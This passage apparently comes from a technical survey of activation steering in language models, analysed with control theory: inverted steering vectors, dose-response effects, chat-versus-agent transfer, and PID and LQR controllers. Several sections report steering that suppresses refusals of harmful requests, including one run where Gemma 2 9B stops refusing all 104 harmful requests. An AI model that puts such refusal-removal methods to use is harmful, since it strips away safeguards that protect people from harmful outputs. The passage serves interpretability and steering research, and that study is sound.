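The response in later heads is useful even without an explanation, because measuring it takes only forward passes. Torop and colleagues used it to improve Inference-Time Intervention, an established method that steers the heads with the highest AUC simultaneously and with the same sign. They reversed the sign for every head with a negative average response and had a judge model rate free text. The reversal improved 27 of 30 results, by 0.9% to 138%. The results cover three models, five concepts and both steering directions, and all three exceptions were in Qwen.

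For refusal in Gemma, they also tried leaving out the heads with negative responses. The judge rated refusal from 1 to 4, and the unsteered model scored 2.45.

| Treatment of heads with a negative response | Steering towards refusal | Steering away from refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Same sign as the others | 2.48 | 2.46 |
| Left out | 2.73 | 2.26 |
| Sign reversed | 3.18 | 2.15 |

Steering every head with the same sign had almost no effect in either direction because the heads' effects largely cancelled out. An experimenter who tried only this would have concluded that refusal couldn't be steered. Leaving out some heads restored part of the effect, and reversing their sign added more, as we would expect if their gains were negative rather than zero. Torop and colleagues chose the number of heads and the dose separately for the original and corrected methods, so part of the difference could come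 from tuning. But with the same number of heads, the corrected method still did better in 147 of 180 comparisons across all models and concepts.

### Inversion in the residual stream

Most steering acts on the residual stream, where strong inversion seems to be rare. Gemma's largest inverted effect there was 0.25, for refusal at layer 29. The stream's steering vector at a given layer is the sum of the differences that all earlier parts add to it, so for small pushes its gain is the sum of their gains. Positive and negative gains would then partly cancel, and the larger total would determine the sign. This could explain why inversion is weaker in the stream, although nobody has measured the sum directly. Strong cases may still exist in other models. One possible example is Gemma 2 2B, where adding the detector of made-up answers caused more made-up answers.

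Azizi and colleagues report inverted residual-stream vectors for three of the four behaviours they tested, but most of this evidence does not establish a negative gain. In their examples, the probability of the intended word minus that of its opposite is only −0.028 to −0.006, and this difference includes any preference the unsteered model already had. Random directions have no intended behaviour to reverse, yet vectors built from them gave a negative result on 60 to 86% of prompts in most settings.

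If the gain is negative, reversing the vector should fix the problem. Azizi and colleagues tried this with generated text. For sycophancy, the reversed vector did worse than the original in 6 of 10 settings. For refusals of harmful requests, it helped but did not bring the refusal rate back to its unsteered level.

| Refusal rate | Unsteered | Original vector | Reversed vector | Directional part | Common part |
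|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 10 | 78% | 44% | 68% | −12 points | −22 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 14 | 62% | 24% | 38% | −7 points | −31 points |

The last two columns split each effect, as before, into a directional part, which changes sign with the vector, and a common part, which does not. The directional part is negative in both models, as expected for an inverted vector, but the common part is larger. Steering in either direction reduced refusals, probably because it damaged the text or changed its wording.

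Azizi and colleagues detected refusals mainly by searching for set phrases, which can miss refusals worded differently. On unsteered responses from Mistral 7B, the search gave a refusal rate of 12% while a judge model gave 52%, and manual inspection supported the judge. A vector that only changes the wording of refusals, from "I cannot" to "that would be illegal", could therefore seem to reduce them.

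Removing a small part of the vector worked better than reversing it. Azizi and colleagues subtracted the component along the 15 directions of highest curvature, which left a vector almost parallel to the original. Steering with it at layer 10 in Qwen raised the refusal rate to 98%. Most of the original vector therefore pointed in a useful direction and a small component interfered, which is a mismatch rather than a sign change in the gain.

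### When more steering gives less behaviour

The most common evidence that a steering effect reverses with dose is a behaviour score that rises and then falls. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found this pattern in a study of 50 behaviours, ranging from double spacing and talking like a pirate to personality traits, deception and imitations of Marie Curie. For each behaviour, they built a difference-of-means vector from 200 examples and added it at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 then rated the responses from 0 to 100 for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question, with a separate call for each.

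Trait scores typically peaked at low to moderate coefficients and then declined, though some formatting and similar traits benefited from stronger steering. Coherence and relevance fell steadily as the coefficient increased, approaching zero at the largest values. Across all trials, coherence averaged 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting.

Damage alone could produce this curve. Suppose the trait keeps getting stronger in coherent responses, but the judge gives incoherent ones a trait score of 0.

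| α | Trait score in coherent responses | Share of responses that are coherent | Average trait score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| 2 | 50 | 95% | 48 |
| 4 | 75 | 85% | 64 |
| 8 | 90 | 45% | 41 |
| 12 | 95 | 10% | 10 |

The average peaks near α = 4, although the vector never weakens the trait in coherent text. A straight line fitted to these averages has a slope of about −1.7 per unit of α, so anyone judging the vector by its slope over the whole range would classify a working vector as inverted. Bas and Novak found negative slopes for most of their persona vectors, probably more because of the range of coefficients than because of the vectors.

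Since Bas and Novak scored coherence separately, they could check this by averaging the trait score over coherent responses only. If the average still declined, that would be better evidence of reversal, but not conclusive. The responses that stay coherent at high doses may be those the vector affected least, which would explain their low trait scores. Comparing two doses using only the prompts that gave coherent responses at both would reduce this problem.

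Another of their experiments seems to support damage as the cause, though vector length might also explain the result. For a vegan persona, scores peaked at low coefficients when the vectors were built from few examples, but kept improving as the coefficient rose when they were built from many. Noise in a small sample could damage the text and cause the early peak. But the vectors built from more examples were also shorter, so the same coefficient produced a smaller push. Plotting the scores against the size of the push would show whether the peak still depends on the number of examples.

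Whatever its cause, the decline gives the judge's rating a negative gain, which would make a feedback controller that relies on the rating adjust α wrongly. The remedy would be to return to a smaller dose, not to reverse the sign of α.

### Reversals without obvious damage

Some responses reverse for reasons other than collapsing text. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies whether a model detects a concept vector injected into its activations. The experiment steered along directions defined by pairs of concepts, and then along the opposite directions. Both directions triggered detection in 23.3% of cases for pairs of concepts that the model had detected when injected singly, compared with 3.2% for pairs that it had not.

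If steering in either direction raises the detection rate, the rate must fall and then rise as α goes from negative to positive, so the gain changes sign. This reversal is real, but it may be specific to detection. Detection depends on the size of a disturbance as well as its direction, whereas there is no obvious reason for steering in both directions to increase flattery or refusal.

When Yap steered the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to be more eager to use tools, intermediate doses made performance worse, but higher doses produced a new, stable pattern of behaviour. Yap attributes the dip to unstable formatting, though the curve also resembles the example with two paths, in which a negative effect saturates and a positive one takes over. If the model tried to call tools at intermediate doses but wrote the calls incorrectly, its tendency to use them may have been rising all along. Counting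 attempted calls as well as valid ones would show whether it was.

For autonomy and deference, the effect grew with the dose until the output suddenly collapsed. The vector's length didn't explain when this happened, and Yap concludes that its direction matters too. An experimenter therefore can't exclude damaged text by setting one maximum length for all vectors.

Researchers sometimes attribute a decline to damage without testing this. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested steering at ten doses between −1.37 and 1.37 times the typical length of the stream. One response rate rose with the dose, then fell back to 0.431 at the largest dose. The paper interprets this fall as ordinary degradation and leaves it out of the dose-response relationship. That is plausible for a push longer than the stream, but the decline alone would look the same if the gain had reversed.

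### The same vector in a chat and in an agent

A vector can also seem to change its effect in a new setting. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) compared ordinary chat with an agent loop, in which the model alternates between reasoning, calling tools and reading the results. Each experiment described here tested one vector, meant to make the model refuse requests, on the same set of about 200 requests in both settings.

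Researchers often summarise such a comparison by dividing the effect in the agent by the effect in the chat at one dose. Pinto shows that this ratio depends heavily on the dose. Suppose refusal follows an S-shaped curve in both settings, with log-odds that rise by 1 per unit of α and a midpoint at α = 5 in the chat and α = 6 in the agent. The ratio is 0.38 at α = 2, 0.61 at α = 5.5 and 0.99 at α = 10. The vector seems much weaker in the agent at low doses and about equally strong at high doses, although neither curve has changed.

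Pinto therefore compares midpoints, the doses at which each fitted curve is halfway between its lower and upper levels. Dose units differ between models, so only the relative shifts are comparable.

| Model | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint in agent | Agent relative to chat | Ratio of effects as the dose rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.84 | 5.85 | 121% | 0.07 to 1.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 17.8 | 17.5 | 99% | 2.01 to 0.91 |
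| Qwen 2.5 7B | 33.0 | 20.6 | 63% | 10.05 to 0.84 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2,320 | 1,434 | 62% | not included |

In each of the three models with ratios, the vector is weaker in the agent than in the chat at some doses and stronger at others. Measuring at only one dose can also make opposite shifts look the same. The ratio was 1.00 for Llama at a dose of 9 and 1.04 for Qwen 2.5 7B at a dose of 53, although the agent needs a larger dose than the chat in Llama and a much smaller one in Qwen.

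The gain doesn't change sign in any of these shifts, because the vector raises refusal in both settings. The setting changes only how much of the vector the operator needs. Differences in stream length can't explain the whole pattern. The stream was 9 to 14% shorter in the agent setting, which makes the same push relatively larger and should have lowered the midpoint in every model, but the midpoint rose in Llama.

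The upward shift in Llama is the least certain result. When Pinto excluded doses at which steering no longer separated the two settings better than random vectors did, the estimate remained positive but its 95% interval included zero. The settings also differed in more than format, because only the chat prompt included an instruction to comply. Without this instruction, the agent may have been easier to push towards refusal, which could explain some of the downward shifts.

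### A false result from two responses

Pinto's largest apparent upward shift came from an inversion in damaged text. In OLMo 2 7B, the fitted midpoints were 16.7 in the chat and 37.1 in the agent, suggesting that the agent needed more than twice the dose.

The analysis counted refusals only among coherent responses. At a dose of 30 in the agent setting, 23% of responses were coherent, and all of those were refusals. At a dose of 43, only 2 of 200 responses were coherent and neither was a refusal, so the measured refusal rate fell from 100% to 0%. The program then fitted a falling curve instead of a rising one and placed its midpoint between these two doses.

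Two technical choices made the error worse. First, the program gave more weight to doses with less uncertainty. It could not compute the uncertainty for the two responses at dose 43, so it assigned them the minimum uncertainty, which gave the least reliable point the most weight. Second, no response in the chat was coherent at that dose, so the program excluded that dose from the chat's curve and fitted the two curves over different ranges.

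A simpler measure, the dose at which the observed refusal rate first passed 50%, put the agent's midpoint 3.6 units below the chat's instead of 20.4 units above it. Pinto excluded the case rather than use the simpler measure as a correction, because neither estimate is reliable. In the remaining cases, every dose had at least 26 scored responses in each setting.

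## Does control theory predict or improve steering?

Control theory could help operators by improving steering methods and by predicting where steering will fail. Researchers have mostly worked on improving the methods. Three of the resulting methods set a target for the activations and come with mathematical results about reaching it.

### Aiming at a target

Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, introduced an early version of the sensor and actuator that Amo Alonso and Pavone prefer. At each layer, the sensor is a linear classifier that reads the residual stream at the last token of a text and predicts how a separate scoring program would rate the text, for example for toxicity. If this reading is outside the range the operator allows, the actuator brings it to the nearest limit by adding

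u = (L − w·h) w / |w|²,

where w contains the classifier's weights, h is the stream and L is the log-odds of the limit. Suppose w has length 1, the reading is 0.93 and the highest allowed value is 0.10. In log-odds these are 2.6 and −2.2, so the controller moves the stream by 4.8 in the direction opposite to w. On a prompt with a reading of 0.05, it does nothing.

The formula itself guarantees that the reading at every steered layer ends up in the allowed range. Cheng and Amo Alonso first state the problem for all layers together, including how each layer changes the pushes made before it. They then leave out those changes because solving for them would slow the model down, so the controller corrects each layer without accounting for the next.

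*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* treats ordinary steering as proportional control, in which the correction is a fixed multiple of the error. The error r at a layer is the usual difference of means. Proportional control tends to leave some error behind. A heater whose power is proportional to the gap between the set temperature and the actual one will settle slightly too cold in winter, because at the set temperature it would give no heat at all. Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control adds a sum of past errors, which keeps growing until the error is gone, and a term for the latest change, which reduces overshoot:

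u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i (r(0) + … + r(k−1)) + K_d (r(k) − r(k−1)).

If r shrinks from 4 to 3 to 2 over three layers, with K_p = 1, K_i = 0.1 and K_d = 0.05, the push at the third layer is 2 + 0.7 − 0.05 = 2.65.

Under conditions that keep errors from growing between layers, the sum provably cancels the part of a steady disturbance that a push can counteract. In an untrained network with 150 layers and in Qwen 2.5 3B, proportional control left a lasting error, while PID control brought it close to zero. However, the method calculates all its vectors beforehand from training examples. It applies the same vectors to every new prompt, whatever the model's activations are, so it cannot correct errors specific to that prompt.

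The method in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* measures the error on the current prompt and predicts how later layers will change it. Its target at each layer is a position along the difference-of-means direction, equal to the length of the difference times a strength λ that the operator chooses. The controller multiplies the gap between the stream and this target by a vector calculated in advance with the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard method from 1960. LQR finds the pushes that minimise a weighted sum of all squared errors and all squared pushes. It works backwards from the last layer and uses each layer's Jacobian to predict how an error will spread.

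Suppose a layer multiplies an error by a, the push comes after the layer, and LQR gives equal weight to the push and the remaining error. The best push is then −a/2 times the original error. For an error of 1, this is −1 if the layer doubles the error, −0.25 if it halves it, and +0.25 if it halves it and reverses its sign. LQR can therefore handle a sign reversal inside the network, provided the Jacobians contain it.

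A theorem gives a limit on how far the steered activations can stray from a reference run. The limit depends on the initial error and the inaccuracy of the linear approximation at each layer. The researchers estimated this inaccuracy from sample runs, and in Gemma 2 2B the measured errors stayed within the calculated limit in ten test runs. A corollary about the position along the steering direction assumes that the reference run is already at the target, which is generally not true because the method takes its reference from the average of the desired examples and sets the target separately through λ.

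### Less toxic text, at different costs

The LQR paper compares several methods on 1,000 prompts from a standard toxicity test, repeated five times. The table shows the percentage of continuations that a classifier rated toxic. Activation addition and mean transport are forms of ordinary difference-of-means steering.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.16 | 5.14 | 3.26 |
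| Activation addition | 1.10 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Mean transport | 0.50 | 0.72 | 3.64 |
| PID steering | 0.86 | 0.70 | 3.52 |
| PID with feedback on the current prompt | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| LQR | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

LQR had the lowest rate in every model. Activation addition came close in Qwen, but it lowered MMLU accuracy by 18 percentage points, compared with about one point for LQR. LQR lowered MMLU accuracy more when it was used for other tasks. In Qwen 2.5 32B, it raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers from 55 to 85 but lowered MMLU accuracy from 83% to 75%.

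The advantage of PID steering is less certain. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* reports that it lowered toxicity in Gemma 2 2B to 0.51%, compared with 0.68% for mean transport, each with an uncertainty of 0.21 points, but mean transport did better in the table above. In Llama 3 8B, the original study found 0.72% for PID steering and 1.21% for mean transport, but the later comparison found almost no difference. Neither method helped in Qwen 2.5 14B. The sum in the PID formula can make the vectors longer, so a fair test would compare the two methods with vectors of equal length.

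Cheng and Amo Alonso used different prompts, so their results can't be added to the table. Their controller made Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B continue texts in Spanish almost every time, and the text was more natural than with the other methods they tried. But activation addition was a weak baseline, because they built its vector from a single pair of words, "hello" and "hola", and added it only at the first token.

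LQR and the feedback version of PID aim at the same target, but only LQR uses Jacobians, so comparing them shows what anticipation adds. The LQR researchers ran both at several strengths on highly toxic prompts. The next table pairs the strongest LQR setting for each model with the PID setting that has the closest toxicity rate. Variety is the share of two-word sequences in the output that are unique, so it falls when text becomes repetitive.

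| Model | Variety without steering | PID toxicity | PID variety | LQR toxicity | LQR variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 1.0% | 0.40 | 0.8% | 0.48 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.62 | 0.4% | 0.58 | 1.0% | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.63 | 1.2% | 0.33 | 2.0% | 0.59 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | 0.7% | 0.27 | 1.3% | 0.55 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.65 | 1.0% | 0.63 | 1.5% | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.76 | 0.0% | 0.67 | 0.0% | 0.76 |

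LQR kept the text more varied in four models, while PID did slightly better in the two Gemma models. The large gap in Llama 3 8B is partly due to the choice of settings, since a milder PID setting gave 2.7% toxicity and a variety of 0.54. Anticipating later layers often helps when steering is strong, but it isn't necessary for good results.

### When the activations obey and the behaviour doesn't

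These guarantees cover only the model's activations, not the text it generates. A controller could hold the residual stream exactly on target while the model's behaviour stays the same or changes in the wrong direction.

This is also why these controllers work without a check on the sign of the gain, although integral control normally depends on it. Adding a vector always moves the residual stream in that vector's direction, so the gain from the added vector to the activation at the steered layer is positive. The gain from activation to behaviour can still be zero or negative, and the guarantees don't cover that gain.

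In one of their own tests, Cheng and Amo Alonso steered only the last layer towards Spanish. The formula forced the classifier's reading there into the Spanish range, but the average probability that the text was Spanish was only 0.40 to 0.45 in three models, compared with 0.92 to 0.99 when they steered every layer from the eighth onwards. If half the prompts were already in Spanish, as in their main test, steering only the last layer may have had no effect at all.

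For toxicity and sentiment, even the most extreme targets didn't remove the attribute completely. The guarantee also helped little on unfamiliar text. The average probability of Spanish in Gemma 2 2B fell from 0.91 on familiar text to 0.61 on parliamentary speeches and 0.29 on code, and the model often wrote in French or Portuguese instead. The classifiers had learned only to tell Spanish from English, so a push away from English was probably enough for them to register Spanish.

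Cheng and Amo Alonso state that the guarantee would extend to the text if, for every possible activation, the classifier gave exactly the score that the remaining layers and the scoring program would produce. They acknowledge that this condition rarely holds.

PID steering corrects only the average error across prompts. If the stream is 1 unit below its target on one prompt and 1 unit above it on another, the average error is zero and the controller has nothing to correct. In Qwen 2.5 14B, where toxicity didn't fall, the controller may have reached its target without changing the behaviour, or it may have missed the target. Measuring the activation error in that run would show which happened.

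LQR steering had a similar problem with refusals. Without steering, Gemma 2 9B refused all 104 harmful requests in a test, and steering eliminated the refusals. But the model did what the request asked in only 14% of cases, according to a classifier. In the rest, it neither refused nor complied. The researchers suggest that complying is related to not refusing but distinct from it in the model's activations. When they steered all token positions instead of only the last, compliance rose to 77%.

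Steering did not clearly move a behaviour the wrong way on average in any of these tests. An inverted steering vector would move the behaviour the wrong way, and a controller that tracked the vector more accurately would make the result worse.

An operator can still choose the target by its effect on behaviour, even though the target doesn't equal the share of texts that show that behaviour. Cheng and Amo Alonso tried targets across the whole range and found that the share of toxic, negative or English texts rose steadily with the target, so an operator can look up the target that produces the share they want. The LQR researchers also tuned their controller on the behaviours they wanted to change.

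This solves the practical problem for familiar prompts, but the assurance then comes from the experiment rather than the theorem. A plot of behaviour against target is a dose-response curve with the target on the horizontal axis, so it can also be flat, bend or slope the wrong way. It has to be measured separately for each behaviour. In the LQR study, stories were steered towards football and church at the same time, using the same λ for both. At λ = 1, 61% of the stories were relevant to football and 18% to church. At λ = 2.5, the figures were 90% and 62%.

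### Do layers react alike on every prompt?

LQR steering calculates its Jacobians once and reuses them for every prompt, which assumes that each layer responds to steering in roughly the same way on all prompts. If so, the layers' responses are unlikely to explain why a vector works on one prompt and has the opposite effect on another.

*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* tests the assumption by comparing 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma 2 2B. Each Jacobian pairs input directions with output directions, and each pair has a factor by which the layer scales a small change along the input direction. A few factors were much larger than the rest. The paper compares the output directions that have the largest factors across Jacobians, using a similarity score that is 1 for a perfect match. For unrelated prompts, the score reached about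 0.8 in early and late layers but was lower in the middle. For prompts on a single topic, it was about 0.5 in the middle layers. Three other models gave similar results.

This is only weak evidence against sign changes that depend on the prompt, because the score ignores input directions and signs. Suppose J turns (1, 0) into (3, 0) and leaves (0, 1) unchanged. Then −J has the same output directions, up to sign, and stretches by the same factors, so the two matrices get a score of 1 even though they have opposite effects on every push.

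A real layer is unlikely to reverse every push, because the residual connection passes each one on unchanged, and the layer's own response would have to be opposite and larger to reverse it. But the layer could reverse pushes in a few directions, and its response tends to be strongest in the dominant directions. The score also doesn't cover the many weaker directions, which may contain most of a steering vector. Operators usually steer in the middle layers, where similarity was lowest. Since the gain is the product of the Jacobians of all later layers, small differences between prompts can compound.

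The success of LQR steering doesn't show that its Jacobians are accurate, because feedback can compensate for errors in them. Even if the Jacobians were identical, the gain could change sign, because it also depends on ∇y, the score's sensitivity to the final stream. For example, swapping the answer letters in a two-option question changes ∇y directly.

An experimenter could separate the two sources of negative gains by calculating ∇y · J · v on each prompt, then again with J replaced by its average over all prompts. Any negative gains that remain would come from the score, and the rest from differences in how the layers react across prompts.

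### Forecasting the outcome

*From Black-Box to White-Box* (Moon, 2025) uses Gramians to find the most important neurons in a network. For a given input, a matrix B lists how much each neuron's activity changes per unit change in the input, and a matrix C lists how much the output changes per unit change in each neuron's activity. The Gramians are BBᵀ and CᵀC. Their product is used to rank internal directions by how easily the input excites them and how strongly they affect the output.

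In Moon's smaller example, the four hidden neurons have sensitivities of 0.740, −0.238, 0.464 and 0.073. The diagonal of the first Gramian contains their squares, 0.55, 0.06, 0.22 and 0.01. These scores fall when neurons saturate, so a version for steering vectors could in principle reveal flat responses. Repeating the calculation at several doses could also reveal one-way responses. But squaring removes the minus sign, so the scores can't reveal a flipped effect. Moon demonstrates the method on two toy networks, the larger with six hidden neurons, and does not steer them.

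*Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* applies a related idea to three Mamba models with 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Its Influence Score adds up how strongly each input token affects all later internal states and outputs. Larger models had higher scores, and the most recent tokens and the middle-to-late layers had the most influence. Only one of the models gave content words higher scores than function words such as "the". Six experiments examined how the score varies with the text, the layer and the sampling temperature, but none compared it with steering results. The score also adds up magnitudes, so it too ignores whether an influence is positive or negative.

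In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied real steering outcomes on a much larger scale. They steered three models of about 2 to 3 billion parameters towards 150 concepts, from using emojis to writing as a caring peer. Combining 50 prompts with many steering strengths and two ways of building the vector gave 1.4 million answers. A judge model labelled each answer as under-steered if the concept was missing, over-steered if the answer was no longer coherent, and successful otherwise. Between 11% and 23% of answers were successful, depending on the model and the type of vector.

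Fan and colleagues predict the label after the steered model has written only its first six tokens. They run the same tokens through the model without steering and compare the two residual streams at several layers. The measurements include the length of the difference between the streams and how closely it points along the steering vector. A classifier built from decision trees uses these measurements to make the prediction.

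Fan and colleagues report accuracy as an F1 score, which combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of cases found, averaged over the three labels. For difference-of-means vectors, the score was about 0.8 on concepts from the training data and 0.72 on new ones. The classifier found 87 to 93% of over-steered answers but, depending on the model and vector, mistook 20 to 37% of successes for under-steering. Fan and colleagues also used the forecasts to find a good steering strength. By trying up to 20 strengths in order of predicted success, they achieved about 98% of the success rate of an exhaustive search while generating 11% as many tokens.

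This is the most useful forecast of the three, but it uses little control theory. The classifier learns from labelled examples and doesn't calculate a gain, a Gramian or a reachable set. It also needs the start of a steered answer, so it can't make a forecast until steering has begun.

The labels don't distinguish flat, one-way and flipped responses either. A vector that suppresses a concept and one that does nothing both count as under-steering. Suppression would be easiest to see on prompts where the concept appeared without steering, but Fan and colleagues excluded those prompts.

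An operator therefore can't use any of these diagnostics to predict which of the three failures will occur. Two measurements from outside control theory come closer. Agreement among activation differences helps predict how many prompts will respond the wrong way, and the reaction of later attention heads usually reveals an inverted vector.

The obvious way to forecast steering failures with control theory is to use the gain, which has a different pattern for each of the three failures. Nettasinghe and Joseph predicted gains in GPT-2-large, but only for small pushes, and they did not predict behaviour. A proper test would calculate the gains for many vectors, prompts and doses, and record the predicted failures before generating and scoring any text. Comparing the accuracy of these forecasts with that of forecasts based on agreement among activation differences would show whether the theory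 adds anything.
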